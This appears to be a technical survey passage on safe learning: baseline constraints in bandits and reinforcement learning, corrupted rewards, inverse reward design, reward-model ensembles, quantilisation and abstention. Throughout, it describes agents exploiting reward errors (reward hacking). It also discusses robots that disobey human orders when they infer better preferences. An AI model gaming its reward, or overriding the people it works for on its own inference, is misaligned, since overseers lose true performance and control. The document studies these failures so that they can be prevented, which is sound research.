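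Reward-model misspecification weakens this guarantee. Conservative UCB estimates each arm's reward from that arm's own data, but CLUCB's proof requires some set of weights to predict every action's expected reward correctly. If no such weights exist, the proof no longer guarantees that the check is valid. The effect may be modest if the features include a constant, because a least-squares fit then reproduces the total of its training rewards almost exactly. The check therefore starts from roughly the right total, and only the prediction for the next round can be far off. Without a constant feature, a misspecified model can get the total wrong too.

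### Baselines in problems with states

Going back to the baseline restores its usual reward at once in a bandit, but it may not in an MDP, because exploration can leave the system in a state where the baseline does badly. The safety condition in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) includes both the baseline's long-run average reward and the span of its bias function. The span measures how much a policy's total reward can depend on the starting state.

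For example, suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per step in normal operation, but needs 20 steps without reward to return to normal after a failed experiment. With α = 0.1, the recovery alone uses 20 × 0.45 = 9 of the reserve, which takes 180 steps of normal operation to build up. So the designer needs to know how well the baseline recovers from unusual states, and records of normal operation may contain little about that.

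### Learning from logged data

Sometimes the learner can't experiment and must improve on the baseline using only records of past decisions. It then needs a guarantee that the new policy will do at least as well as the baseline once deployed. Kazerouni and colleagues describe two approaches. A model-based method builds a simulator from the records and learns in it, so its guarantee has to allow for the simulator's errors. A model-free method learns directly from the records, which suits fields with plentiful data, such as online marketing.

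The data support switching from the baseline to an alternative only when a lower bound on the alternative's average reward exceeds the baseline's average. Suppose the baseline averages 0.5 in some situation and an alternative has averaged 0.6. A 95 percent lower bound on the alternative is about 0.33 with 20 records, which is too low to support a change, and about 0.57 with 2,000 records, which is high enough. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, which Laroche and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies this idea to each action. The learned policy copies the baseline's probabilities for actions with too few records and improves on the baseline elsewhere.

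The baseline determines what the learner can find out. If a doctor has never prescribed drug B to patients over 60, her records can't show whether it would help them. A baseline that varies its choices lets the learner improve more than one that always does the same thing, even if both earn the same reward.

### When people only compare options

Many systems, including language models fine-tuned on human preferences, learn from people's choices between two options. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) extends baseline constraints to this setting. In each round, the learner shows a user two items and sees only which one the user prefers. Each item has a hidden utility, and the probability that the user prefers it depends on the difference between the two utilities.

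CLUCB's check doesn't carry over to learning from comparisons, because comparisons don't show the overall level of utility. Items with utilities of 1 and 2 produce the same choices as items with utilities of 101 and 102. A lower bound on total utility can therefore stay loose no matter how much data the learner collects, and the check may never allow it to explore. Deb and colleagues proved that this can cause linear regret even when the learner knows the baseline's utilities exactly. They add that a learner with that knowledge could avoid the problem by changing the check to measure utilities relative to the baseline.

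Scoring each item by its probability of beating the best available item avoids using absolute utilities. The best item scores 0.5. The constraint requires the score of the better item in each displayed pair, summed over rounds, to be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's total.

Their algorithm for linear utilities, MaxInP-BC, keeps a running credit total that starts at zero. It drops items that are clearly worse than another, and from the rest proposes the pair whose comparison would be most informative. It also computes c, an upper limit on how far the pair's average utility falls below that of the best item. If the baseline's score is s, showing the pair changes the credit by

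1/2 − c/4 − (1 − α)s

The learner shows the pair only if the credit would stay at or above zero. Otherwise it falls back and gains αs. With s = 0.4 and α = 0.1, each fallback adds 0.04. A pair with c = 2 subtracts 0.36, which again takes nine fallbacks to offset. Once c is below 0.56, proposed pairs add credit.

When the check fails, MaxInP-BC pairs the baseline with the promising item it would learn most from. This fallback is the most original part of the design. Pairing the baseline with itself would also be safe, but the result would be a coin flip, so the learner would stop learning just when it was too uncertain to explore. The fallback pair satisfies the constraint because only the better item counts, and its uncertainty, as the algorithm measures it, is at least half that of the rejected pair. The sum of the c values therefore grows roughly as √t, while the available credit grows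 in proportion to t. After some point the check always passes, so the number of fallbacks is finite. Total regret is of the same order as without the constraint, plus a term that doesn't grow with time.

Users may still see one poor item in a pair, since the constraint applies only to the better one. The designer also has to know the baseline's score, or at least bounds on it, which means knowing roughly how far the baseline is from the best item. This gap is harder to get from company records than an average reward.

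Deb and colleagues ran 50 simulated problems for 10,000 rounds each, with ten features, 50 items and α = 0.05. The unconstrained algorithm's average score fell to 0.839 of the baseline's and stayed below the required 0.95 for about 100 rounds. MaxInP-BC's average score never fell below 0.991 of the baseline's, and its regret was 1.39 times the unconstrained algorithm's. A policy of always showing the baseline had 3.5 times the regret of MaxInP-BC. A second algorithm, BTIGW-BC, handles more general utilities if the model class contains the true utility function. It also satisfied its constraint and had 2.69 times the regret of its unconstrained counterpart.

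These are averages over the 50 problems, so they don't rule out violations in single runs. The experiments also used a confidence radius for MaxInP-BC that was a twentieth of what the proof requires, so Deb and colleagues describe the safety they observed as only empirical. The proved limit on fallbacks would have been little use here, because it is on the order of hundreds of billions of rounds if utilities can differ by 4 and the baseline scores 0.4.

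### A stricter promise and its cost

Under a 10 percent allowance, the total permitted loss grows with time. If the baseline earns a reward of 0.5 per round, the learner may lose 50 over 1,000 rounds and 50,000 over a million. A designer might prefer a guarantee that the learner never falls more than a fixed amount behind the baseline.

Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, showed that if a learner sees only the rewards of the arms it plays, keeping this promise of constant regret against one fixed arm makes its worst-case regret against the others grow linearly with the number of rounds. Suppose the learner's total reward may fall at most 10 below the baseline's on average, and the only other arm is 0.01 worse per play. The learner can play that arm only about 1,000 times. With unit noise, an average over 1,000 plays still has a typical error of about 0.03, so the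 learner can't reliably tell this arm from one that is 0.01 better than the baseline. It has to stay with the baseline in both cases, and if the other arm is better, it loses 0.01 per round, or 10,000 over a million rounds.

In Wu and colleagues' settings for Lattimore's Unbalanced MOSS algorithm, the regret allowed against the baseline times the regret allowed against any other arm equals nK, where n is the number of rounds and K is the number of alternatives to the baseline. With four alternatives and a million rounds, the allowed regret could be 2,000 against every arm. Reducing it to 10 against the baseline raises it to 400,000 against each other arm.

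There are two ways around this. One is to let the learner see what every arm would have earned, so that it can evaluate alternatives without playing them. The other is to require a baseline that already plays every arm with some minimum probability δ (a different quantity from the chance of error above), as Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) do in *Best of Both Worlds*. The learner then gets information about every arm while following the baseline, and this exploration doesn't count as regret against it. Müller et al. prove regret of at most 1 against such a baseline and of order √T/δ, up to logarithmic factors, against the best strategy.

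When the baseline must play every arm with probability at least δ, the learner's performance is guaranteed only relative to a policy that already explores. With 100 arms and δ = 0.001, a baseline that mostly plays one trusted arm must still play the others 9.9 percent of the time. If those arms earn 0.4 less on average, the baseline earns about 0.04 less per round than the trusted arm, or about 40,000 less over a million rounds. Regret against the trusted arm still grows linearly, but the designer accepted that loss in advance by choosing this baseline. That seems reasonable for a website that already runs random trials, but it would be hard to defend in a hospital if doctors believe some of the treatments are harmful.

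### Starting on the fallback

Phased aggression, the method behind these guarantees, starts close to the fallback policy and moves away from it only as evidence builds up. Let R be an upper bound on an ordinary learner's regret. The algorithm gives the learner weight w and the fallback policy weight 1 − w, starting with w = 1/R. Since the learner can fall at most R behind the fallback policy, the mixture can initially fall at most wR = 1 behind.

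The algorithm starts a new phase when some fixed strategy has beaten the baseline by more than 2R. The learner is within R of that strategy, so it has beaten the baseline by more than R, and the mixture has gained at least 1. The algorithm then restarts the learner and doubles w. The second phase can lose 2 but gains at least 2 if it ends the same way, and for the third phase both amounts are 4. Gains from earlier phases always cover all but 1 of what the current phase can lose. If R is 1,000, the learner gets full control after ten doublings.

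*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) applies this to problems where the learner sees the result of every action after each round. Its algorithm, COMPASS-Hedge, uses Hedge, a standard method that gives more weight to actions with lower past losses. Because the algorithm sees every result, the baseline can be a single fixed action.

Earlier versions of phased aggression needed R in advance. An R large enough for the worst case would keep the algorithm on the baseline too long in an easy problem, so COMPASS-Hedge starts with a limit of 2. When Hedge's regret exceeds the limit, the algorithm at least doubles the limit, returns most of the weight to the baseline and starts again.

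Hu and colleagues describe the resulting regret against the baseline as constant, but their theorem gives order log² T in every environment, because each restart can add to the loss. For a million rounds, log² T is about 190, before any constant factor. Up to logarithmic factors, regret against the best action is of order √T if an adversary sets the losses and of order 1/Δ if the losses come from a fixed distribution, where Δ is the gap between the best action and the next best. The √T bound requires that the adversary not react too strongly to the learner's past choices.

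In a test on daily returns of S&P 500 stocks from 2015 to 2024, COMPASS-Hedge stayed close to SPY, a fund that tracks the index, while two versions of plain Hedge fell well behind it. COMPASS-Hedge also had less regret than either version against NVIDIA, the best single stock in hindsight. Stock returns suit the method because investors can see the returns on stocks they didn't buy. In most of the problems discussed so far, however, the learner sees only the result of its own action, and the test covers only one market over one decade.

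### Delayed feedback

Feedback can also arrive late. A doctor may not learn for months whether a treatment worked, and meanwhile she continues to prescribe it. In *Prudent-Banker*, Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) consider bandits with adversarial losses, where the learner sees only the results of the actions it chose, after arbitrary delays. The missing results can make the baseline look worse or better than it is, so the test may trigger a new phase at the wrong time.

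Prudent-Banker adds a margin to the test's threshold to cover the missing results. The margin is (√(8D + 1) − 1)/δ, where D is the sum of all delays and δ is the baseline's minimum probability for each arm. D isn't known in advance, so the algorithm starts with a guess of 1. When the total observed delay exceeds the guess, it restarts with a guess of twice that total and goes back to relying mainly on the baseline. It also restarts when it finds evidence against the baseline, but that restart gives the learner more control.

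Without delays, regret is constant against the baseline and of order √(T/δ) against the best arm, up to logarithmic factors. Müller and colleagues' earlier bound was √T/δ. For a million rounds and δ = 0.001, that bound is a million, which guarantees nothing, whereas √(T/δ) is about 32,000. Delays add a term of order √(D/δ) to the regret against the best arm and raise regret against the baseline to order 1 + log D. Hu and colleagues prove that no algorithm with such small regret against the baseline can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors.

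The Prudent-Banker experiment used 100 arms, 50,000 rounds and δ = 0.001, and covered three cases with no delays, moderate delays and occasional very long delays. The algorithm's loss stayed close to the baseline's in all three and was often lower. But the baseline gave about 90 percent of its weight to the arm that was best in hindsight, so the experiment tests safety and shows little about how quickly the algorithm would leave a poor baseline.

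It also can't have used the constants in the printed algorithm. Those constants put the threshold for the first change of phase at about 300,000, even without delays. The learner's expected advantage over the baseline can't exceed 50,000 in 50,000 rounds, so the test would almost never trigger that change. Yet in the experiment without delays, the learner's weight rose to 1. As with Safe-FALCON, a designer would have to tune the threshold, and the proof would no longer apply.

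### The floor applies only to observed reward

All these methods compute their reserves and test their baselines with the feedback the learner receives. If that feedback is wrong, the guarantee covers observed reward rather than true reward. In the earlier bandit, the baseline has an observed and a true reward of 0.5, while an exploit has an observed reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 0.1. With α = 0.1, Conservative UCB would play the baseline often at first because its lower bound on the exploit would be low. As the bound rose, the check would pass more easily. While it played the exploit, the observed total would grow twice as fast as the floor, but the true total would grow less than a quarter as fast.

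The constraint can even increase the damage. Each round on the exploit adds 0.45 to the apparent reserve, enough to allow a round on an arm that gives no reward. A learner that inflates its reward can therefore take more risks. Preference feedback has the same weakness, because an answer that people wrongly prefer earns credit as if it were better.

A baseline constraint would still protect the true reward if the designer could show that the observed reward never exceeds the true reward by more than a small amount ε per round. After t rounds, the total true reward would then stay above the floor minus εt. For the exploit, ε is 0.8, which is more than the baseline earns per round.

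## Detecting a wrong reward signal with evidence beyond the reward

Suppose the three-option bandit could be in either of two worlds. In both, the baseline earns 0.5, the honest improvement earns 0.7, and the exploit has an observed reward of 0.9. The exploit's true reward is also 0.9 in the first world, but 0.1 in the second. An agent that sees only its own actions and observed rewards gets the same data in either world, so any trigger based on those data fires equally often in both. A trigger that stops the exploit 95 percent of the time in the second world also stops it 95 percent of the time in the first, where it is the best option.

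More data or a cleverer test can't change this. The agent needs evidence that would look different in the two worlds. That evidence may come from the circumstances in which the designer wrote the reward, from people's orders and corrections, or from separately trained reward models that disagree. (An unfamiliar situation, or behaviour far from a trusted policy's, can also be a warning.)

### What no agent can learn from its reward alone

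Everitt and colleagues turned the two-world argument into a theorem by pairing each world with a mirror image. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and state s has a true reward of R(s), then its true reward in the mirror world is 1 − R(s), and a different corruption function produces the same observed rewards. An agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per round.

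Suppose the best policy in one world would earn 900 over 1,000 rounds and the worst would earn 100. In the mirror world, their earnings are swapped. The best totals in the two worlds add up to 1,800 and the agent's totals add up to 1,000, so its two regrets add up to 800, and at least one of them is 400 or more. The worst possible policy has a regret of 800. In general, if any true reward can occur with any corruption, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. In that case, a house robot whose reward sensor reads the maximum in the shower has as much reason to suspect the reward it gets for baking cakes as the reward it gets in the shower.

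The designer therefore has to assume something about the errors. Everitt and colleagues reject the natural assumption that the observed reward is always close to the true one, because all their examples violate it, including the shower and the boat race. That assumption would also make a baseline constraint work.

They assume instead that at most q states have corrupt rewards. They also make the problem easier by letting the agent reach any state and stay there, and by making high true rewards common. Even so, an agent can fail badly when it tries to maximize true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence of it. Once it has seen every state, such an agent typically prefers one value of observed reward, and in some world that fits the assumptions, that value belongs to a corrupt state. With 100 risky states, two corrupt ones are enough for an average regret of 0.99 per step. This is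 a worst case, and the agent may do well in many other worlds, but it can't tell which kind it is in.

### Checking a reward from somewhere else

An ordinary learner observes a state's reward only while in that state. If standing in the shower breaks a robot's reward sensor, the robot never gets a reliable reading of the shower's reward. Everitt and colleagues call feedback "decoupled" when the agent can also learn about a state's reward from other states, for example by asking someone in the kitchen whether showering is useful.

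Suppose there are two states, and at most one of them distorts what the agent observes there. An ordinary learner, which sees only the current state's reward, reads 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, but if one reading is wrong, they could also both be 0 or both be 1. If each state also gives a reading for the other, and both states give 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2, then these readings must be right, because any other true rewards would require both states to be corrupt.

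Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward in finite time, and that its average regret goes to zero, if it can observe each state's reward either from a place known to be safe or from more than 2q places, where q is the maximum number of corrupt places. In the second case the agent takes a majority vote, so if at most three places are corrupt, seven observations from different places are enough. The proof uses a random walk, and its bound on the learning time is nearly 10¹⁷ steps for a five-by-five grid with five actions, so it shows only that learning is possible.

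Careful human evaluations could meet the condition if people give them when the agent is back in the lab. Stories could also meet it, because they can describe any state and can reach the agent almost anywhere. Watching a supervisor act is less reliable, because the agent learns mostly about the value of states close to the current one. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, an agent misreads the supervisor's action whenever it is in a particular state and concludes that she wants it to stay there, and nothing it observes from the other state contradicts this.

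The vote also assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it gets the reading. A supervisor who wrongly believes that a state is good will say so wherever the agent asks her, so even a hundred readings from her will all contain the same mistake.

### The stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer writes as evidence about the one she intended, interpreted in light of the situations she had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, and her training maps contain none. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so the missing penalty is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

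In the formal model, a reward is a list of weights on features such as terrain types. The probability that Alice writes w̃ when she intends w is proportional to

exp(β·w·φ̃)

where φ̃ is the average feature total of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training, and β is larger for a more skilled designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate w. An exact calculation would compare w̃ with every reward Alice could have written and solve a planning problem for each, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. In one version, the agent treats w̃ as if it were β demonstrations of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training, and infers the intended reward from those.

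The two worlds from the start of this section can serve as two candidate rewards:

| Option | Candidate A | Candidate B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Honest improvement | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Exploit | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the exploit wasn't available in training, both candidates fit the stated reward equally well, so their probabilities don't change. If candidate A has a probability of 80 percent, the exploit's expected reward is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so an agent that maximises expected reward still picks it. An agent that maximises the worst case picks the honest improvement, which earns 0.2 less per round than the exploit if A is true and 0.6 more if B is true. If the honest improvement earned only 0.3 under a third candidate, this agent would return to the baseline. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim more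 generally as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sampled candidates.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested worst-case planning on grid maps by measuring how often a robot entered lava. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while the test maps were 5 percent lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a direct indicator for lava that did not affect the stated reward. In a harder version, it saw only 50 numbers for each cell, and the designer had fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target. In both versions, the robot using worst-case planning entered lava less often than one that took the stated reward literally. All methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, partly because it could label lava as target.

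Another experiment imitated reward hacking with two sensors that agreed throughout training. In the test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The robot that took the reward literally could head for the lava, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors agreed on.

A robot that avoids unknown terrain also misses good surprises, such as a pot of gold. The method needs at least one candidate reward that is reasonably close to the true one. If the robot described terrain by its colour values, for example, a weighted sum of those values would probably not capture what Alice wants.

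Mechergui and Sreedharan object to inverse reward design's assumption that a single reward is right both in the designer's picture of the world and in the real one. They use their example of a supervisor who confuses two switches to argue that such a reward may not exist. They would have the agent infer the designer's expectations instead, because those still apply in the real world. The objection seems strongest when the designer never sees her reward in use, since if she watched the agent train, she would soon notice it pressing the wrong switch.

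### Planning for the worst consistent reward

In *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) consider every reward function under which an expert's policy earns within ε of the highest possible total reward, without assigning probabilities to these candidates. They then use maxmin planning to pick the policy whose lowest total reward across the candidates is highest.

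In one example, an expert takes the top one of two routes. The top route earns 100 under reward w₁ and 70 under w₂, while the bottom route earns 90 under both. With ε = 25, both rewards are consistent with the expert's choice, because even under w₂ the top route earns only 20 less than the best route. The top route earns 70 in the worst case and the bottom route earns 90, so the agent takes the bottom route instead of following the expert.

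The answer changes if the agent measures rewards relative to the expert's route. The bottom route then gains 20 under w₂ but loses 10 under w₁, so its worst case is −10, compared with 0 for the top route, and the agent follows the expert. If it measures rewards relative to the bottom route, the top route's worst case is −20, and the agent takes the bottom route. Neither route is better under both rewards, so the agent chooses whichever one is the reference.

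Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into the same problem. If the reference is the starting state, an agent that is very unsure what its designer wants will try to stay where it is. If the reference is average behaviour in training, the agent will try to repeat that behaviour, which worked best in their tests. The reference point therefore determines the fallback policy. If the designer doesn't choose a reference point explicitly, it defaults to whatever a value of zero means in the features.

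The two groups also disagree about how pessimistic to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prefer a version in which the worst candidate reward can change from step to step. A route across two unknown terrains then counts as bad on both, even if no single candidate penalises both. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be too pessimistic, and apply one candidate to the whole problem. The stepwise version was substantially more robust in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests, probably because their agent worked from a limited sample of candidates. If one candidate had applied to the whole route, the agent would have needed a sampled candidate that penalised every bad terrain. Huang and colleagues' method searches the full set of consistent rewards, so it needs the extra pessimism less.

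Searching the full set takes a lot of computation, though, because even the faster of the two algorithms solves a complete planning problem in each iteration. With five features, it is guaranteed to come within 0.1 of the best worst case, with 95 percent confidence, only after about 12 million iterations.

In a gridworld test by Huang and colleagues, the expert's 10 × 10 map had four of the five terrain types. The agent then had to cross a 50 × 50 map with all five, and it never entered the fifth. Another test used a cart that balances a pole, with an unexplained block on each side of the track. One expert had met only the left block and kept away from it. After learning from this expert, the agent avoided both blocks. When the researchers added a second expert, who had met the right block and moved past it freely, the agent began to use the right side as well. Good evidence can therefore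 undo unnecessary caution without a separate rule for returning control.

### Orders that no known preference explains

Both planning methods assume that the right reward is among the candidates or close to one of them. Human orders can test this assumption. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order in every round, infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far, and may disobey. If the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model is right, the robot can earn more reward for her than it would by obeying. If the model lacks a feature she cares about, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than one that always obeys.

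Their test for a missing feature uses maximum-likelihood estimation, which picks the preferences that make the observed orders most probable. After a single order, the robot picks preferences under which that order is optimal, so it should obey, unless the order isn't optimal under any preferences it can represent. If speed is the only feature the robot knows, only the fastest and slowest options can be optimal. An order to take an option of middling speed must then reflect either a feature other than speed or a mistake.

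The robot always obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it checks whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order so far. If the share of orders it would have obeyed is below 1 − ε, it concludes that its model lacks a feature and obeys permanently. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimate. With an ε below 0.1, a single order out of ten that fails this check is enough to make obedience permanent. The robot doesn't need to know how error-prone the person is, since a wrong guess only rescales the estimate and doesn't change the robot's choices.

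In simulations with ten actions and randomly drawn preferences, robots with missing features earned more with this test than without it. Robots with no missing features did equally well either way.

But the test loses power as the robot's model includes more features. With ten actions and randomly drawn features, a robot that models nine features can always find preferences that make any given action optimal. No single order can then reveal that the person also cares about a tenth feature. Milli and colleagues still recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few, because irrelevant ones make it more obedient and it eventually learns to ignore them.

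### Learning less from unexplained corrections

A robot can also vary the strength of its response. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, point out that methods for tracking uncertainty over objectives estimate which candidate is right but don't check whether any of them is. If a person pushes a robot arm away from her body, but the arm's model covers only its distance from the table, the robot will treat the push as information about how far from the table it should be.

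Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give each correction a confidence score:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions in a push, and λ is the weight on effort. For example, with k = 7, λ = 1 and ‖u‖² = 10, a push almost straight towards the table might have ‖u*‖² = 9, which gives a score of 3.5, while a mostly sideways push might have ‖u*‖² = 2, which gives about 0.44. A low score suggests that much of the person's effort went into something the robot has no feature for.

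The robot converts this score into a probability that its features explain the correction, using earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. It then multiplies its usual update by roughly this probability. When the probability is near zero, the robot keeps its previous objective as the fallback.

Twelve participants tested the method on a seven-joint arm carrying a cup. In two tasks the arm held the cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. In one task of each pair, the robot's model lacked the feature that participants were trying to correct, and there the new method had significantly lower regret than one that trusted every correction fully (p = 0.001). When the model had the right feature, there was no significant difference (p = 0.9991). Participants' ratings of unintended learning also differed between the methods (p = 0.0046), but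 their ratings of whether the robot completed the task or understood them did not. The lack of difference in those ratings makes sense, because a robot that ignores a correction doesn't learn from it to hold the cup upright.

In a separate exercise, the robot was sometimes confident in a wrong explanation of what people wanted. Twelve people moved its arm so as to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a feature that the robot's model lacked. From one starting position, the robot correctly had low confidence in every candidate explanation. From another, some of the paths also happened to stay clear of a laptop, which its model did include. Given one such path, the robot confidently inferred that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Its confidence fell when it considered all 12 paths together.

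These experiments cover only a few features and one type of task. Bobu and colleagues expect detection to get harder with more expressive models, because almost any single correction will fit some candidate. It would then take many varied corrections to show that no candidate fits them all.

### Disagreement among learned reward models

When a language model trains on a reward learned from human preferences, one way to look for errors in that reward is to train several reward models and see where their scores differ.

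*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) considers three ways to combine the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple λ of the variance from the average. Suppose three models score two responses as follows, with λ = 1:

| Response | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.1 | 0.49 |
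| Y | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 0.56 |

Averaging the scores ranks X above Y, so it gives no protection if the two high scores are mistakes. Using the lowest score ranks Y above X, and it prevents the policy from exploiting such mistakes as long as at least one model doesn't overestimate the true reward. The variance penalty also ranks Y higher here, but it would rank X higher if λ were below about 0.48. The designer therefore has to decide in advance how much disagreement should count, with little guidance except trial and error.

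*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that ensembles also need additional memory and computation, even when each member is a light adaptation of a shared model. It therefore looks for an uncertainty estimate that designers can add to a single trained reward model.

These methods lower the reward for doubtful responses but never switch to a fallback policy. A designer could use them to trigger one by setting a limit on the variance and using a trusted model's response whenever the variance for a new response exceeds that limit.

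### When all the candidates share an error

Agreement between reward models is weak evidence that their scores are right if they all learned from the same data. If the people who compared responses tended to prefer long ones, every model may overrate length and their scores will still agree. In the three-option bandit, a dozen models trained on the same faulty readings would all give the exploit 0.9, with a variance of zero.

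Suppose each of five reward models has a 20 percent chance of overrating a given bad response. If their errors are independent, all five overrate it about 3 times in 10,000. If half of that 20 percent comes from a bias in the data they share, all five overrate it at least 10 percent of the time, and adding more models with the same bias can't bring the rate below 10 percent. Even independent errors leave some risk. Out of 100,000 bad responses, all five models would overrate about 32, and training pushes the policy towards those responses because they score highly.

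The other methods have the same weakness. Inverse reward design can't recover a reward that is missing from its candidates, and maxmin planning assumes the expert is nearly optimal. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, five models trained on the same labels provide closer to one view of the reward than five.

Everitt and colleagues propose combining different kinds of evidence. They note that people learn values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgements. A bias in one source won't necessarily appear in the others, although it can if the same people supply all of them.

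A designer could also widen the set of candidate rewards, as Milli and colleagues recommend for features. A wider set is more likely to include the true reward, but it also makes worst-case planning more cautious. An agent that considered every possible reward would have no reason to leave its fallback.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important. At least some of these questions should be about randomly chosen cases, or cases that all the candidate reward functions score highly, because asking only about cases where the candidates disagree would miss an error they all share.

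### Limiting the damage without finding the error

When no further evidence is available, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent choose at random among all options whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of picking the highest. This is called quantilisation. It helps because a maximising agent seeks out states where an error inflates the reward, while a random choice among many states with high observed reward seldom picks one with such an error.

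Under their assumptions that high-reward states are common and the agent can stay where it likes, the best threshold limits average regret to

1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

where q of the n states may be corrupt. If 0.1 percent are corrupt, the limit is about 0.06. If 10 percent are, it is about 0.53, so the method is useful mainly when errors are rare.

An experiment compared quantilising agents with Q-learning, a standard learning method, on a 25-tile grid. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and each goal tile had a true reward of 0.9. With four goal tiles, Q-learning averaged a true reward of about 0.01 because it stayed on the corrupt tile, while quantilising agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With one goal tile, quantilising agents averaged between 0.05 and 0.38. Under the definition of quantilisation, all three thresholds tested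 should have led the agent to choose evenly between the goal and the corrupt tile, for an average of about 0.45, so the implementation seems to have differed from the definition.

Results also varied widely from run to run, because the agent chooses a tile once and stays there. With four goal tiles and one corrupt tile, about one run in five should end on the corrupt tile. A company running many copies of the agent could perhaps accept those odds, but they would be hard to accept for a single agent whose mistakes can't be undone.

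## Abstaining in unfamiliar situations when errors cannot be undone

A reserve like Conservative UCB's can't cover a mistake with no limit on its losses, such as crashing a car, so the agent needs a fallback it can use before any loss occurs. The simplest is to abstain, which means taking a default action that the designer knows is safe. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, describe abstaining as deferring to a safe default or an expert when predictions are uncertain.

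An agent that avoids every unknown action also misses the good ones. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one untried action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. No method can guarantee high reward here without a further assumption, for example that all errors are recoverable, that the agent knows the dangers in advance, or that it can ask a mentor for help.

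In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) do not rely on a mentor. They assume that the agent can always abstain safely and that reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar.

### How far committing is certain to pay

In each round of Liaw and Plaut's model, the agent sees an input x, a list of n numbers, and either abstains or commits. Abstaining gives a reward of 0. Committing means following an existing task policy, and its reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent sees a noisy version of this reward only if it commits. The inputs are independent draws from one distribution.

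The origin stands for the situations the policy was trained on, where committing earns a positive reward on average. An input's distance from the origin, ‖x‖, measures how unfamiliar it is. The average reward for committing satisfies a Lipschitz condition, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance between any two inputs.

Suppose committing gives a reward of 0.8 at the origin and L is 0.2. At distance d from the origin, the reward is at least 0.8 − 0.2d, so it can't be negative unless d is greater than 4.

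| Distance from the origin | Lowest possible reward | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | −1.2 | 1 |
| 100 | −19.2 | 1 |

Past a distance of 4, committing may still be the better choice, but the possible gain stays at 1 while the possible loss keeps growing. In general, committing is certain to be the better choice up to a distance of r/L, where r is the reward at the origin. The agent doesn't know r at the start and can learn more about it only by committing.

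### Why caution is necessary and when it fails

Liaw and Plaut first prove that an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If the reward for committing is 1 − L‖x‖, the expected regret of the first round is at least L times the average of ‖x‖, minus 1. This is infinite for input distributions where the average of ‖x‖ is infinite.

The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, is one of them. With L = 1, the probability of an input beyond distance d falls roughly as 1/d while the loss grows as d, so every tenfold increase in distance adds about 1.5 to the expected loss, without limit. The result also applies to agents that commit in the first round only with some fixed probability, and to agents that wait a fixed number of rounds before committing regardless of the input. But it depends on the heavy tails: if the inputs follow a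 normal distribution with a variance of 5, the expected loss from the first commit is only about 1.

The other theorem concerns an agent that sees only very unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a run lasts T = 1,000 rounds, every input is at distance 1,000, and L is 1. Committing always gives a reward of 1 in a good world, but in a bad world it gives 1 − ‖x‖, which is −999 at this distance. Both worlds satisfy the model's assumptions, and the agent cannot tell them apart until it commits.

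If each world is equally likely, an agent that never commits has an average regret of 500, because it misses 1,000 in the good world. An agent that commits even once has an average regret of at least 499.5, because it loses 999 in the bad world. Mixing the two behaviours does no better, so regret is about 500 or more in at least one world. The same argument works for every large T if the inputs lie at distance T, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

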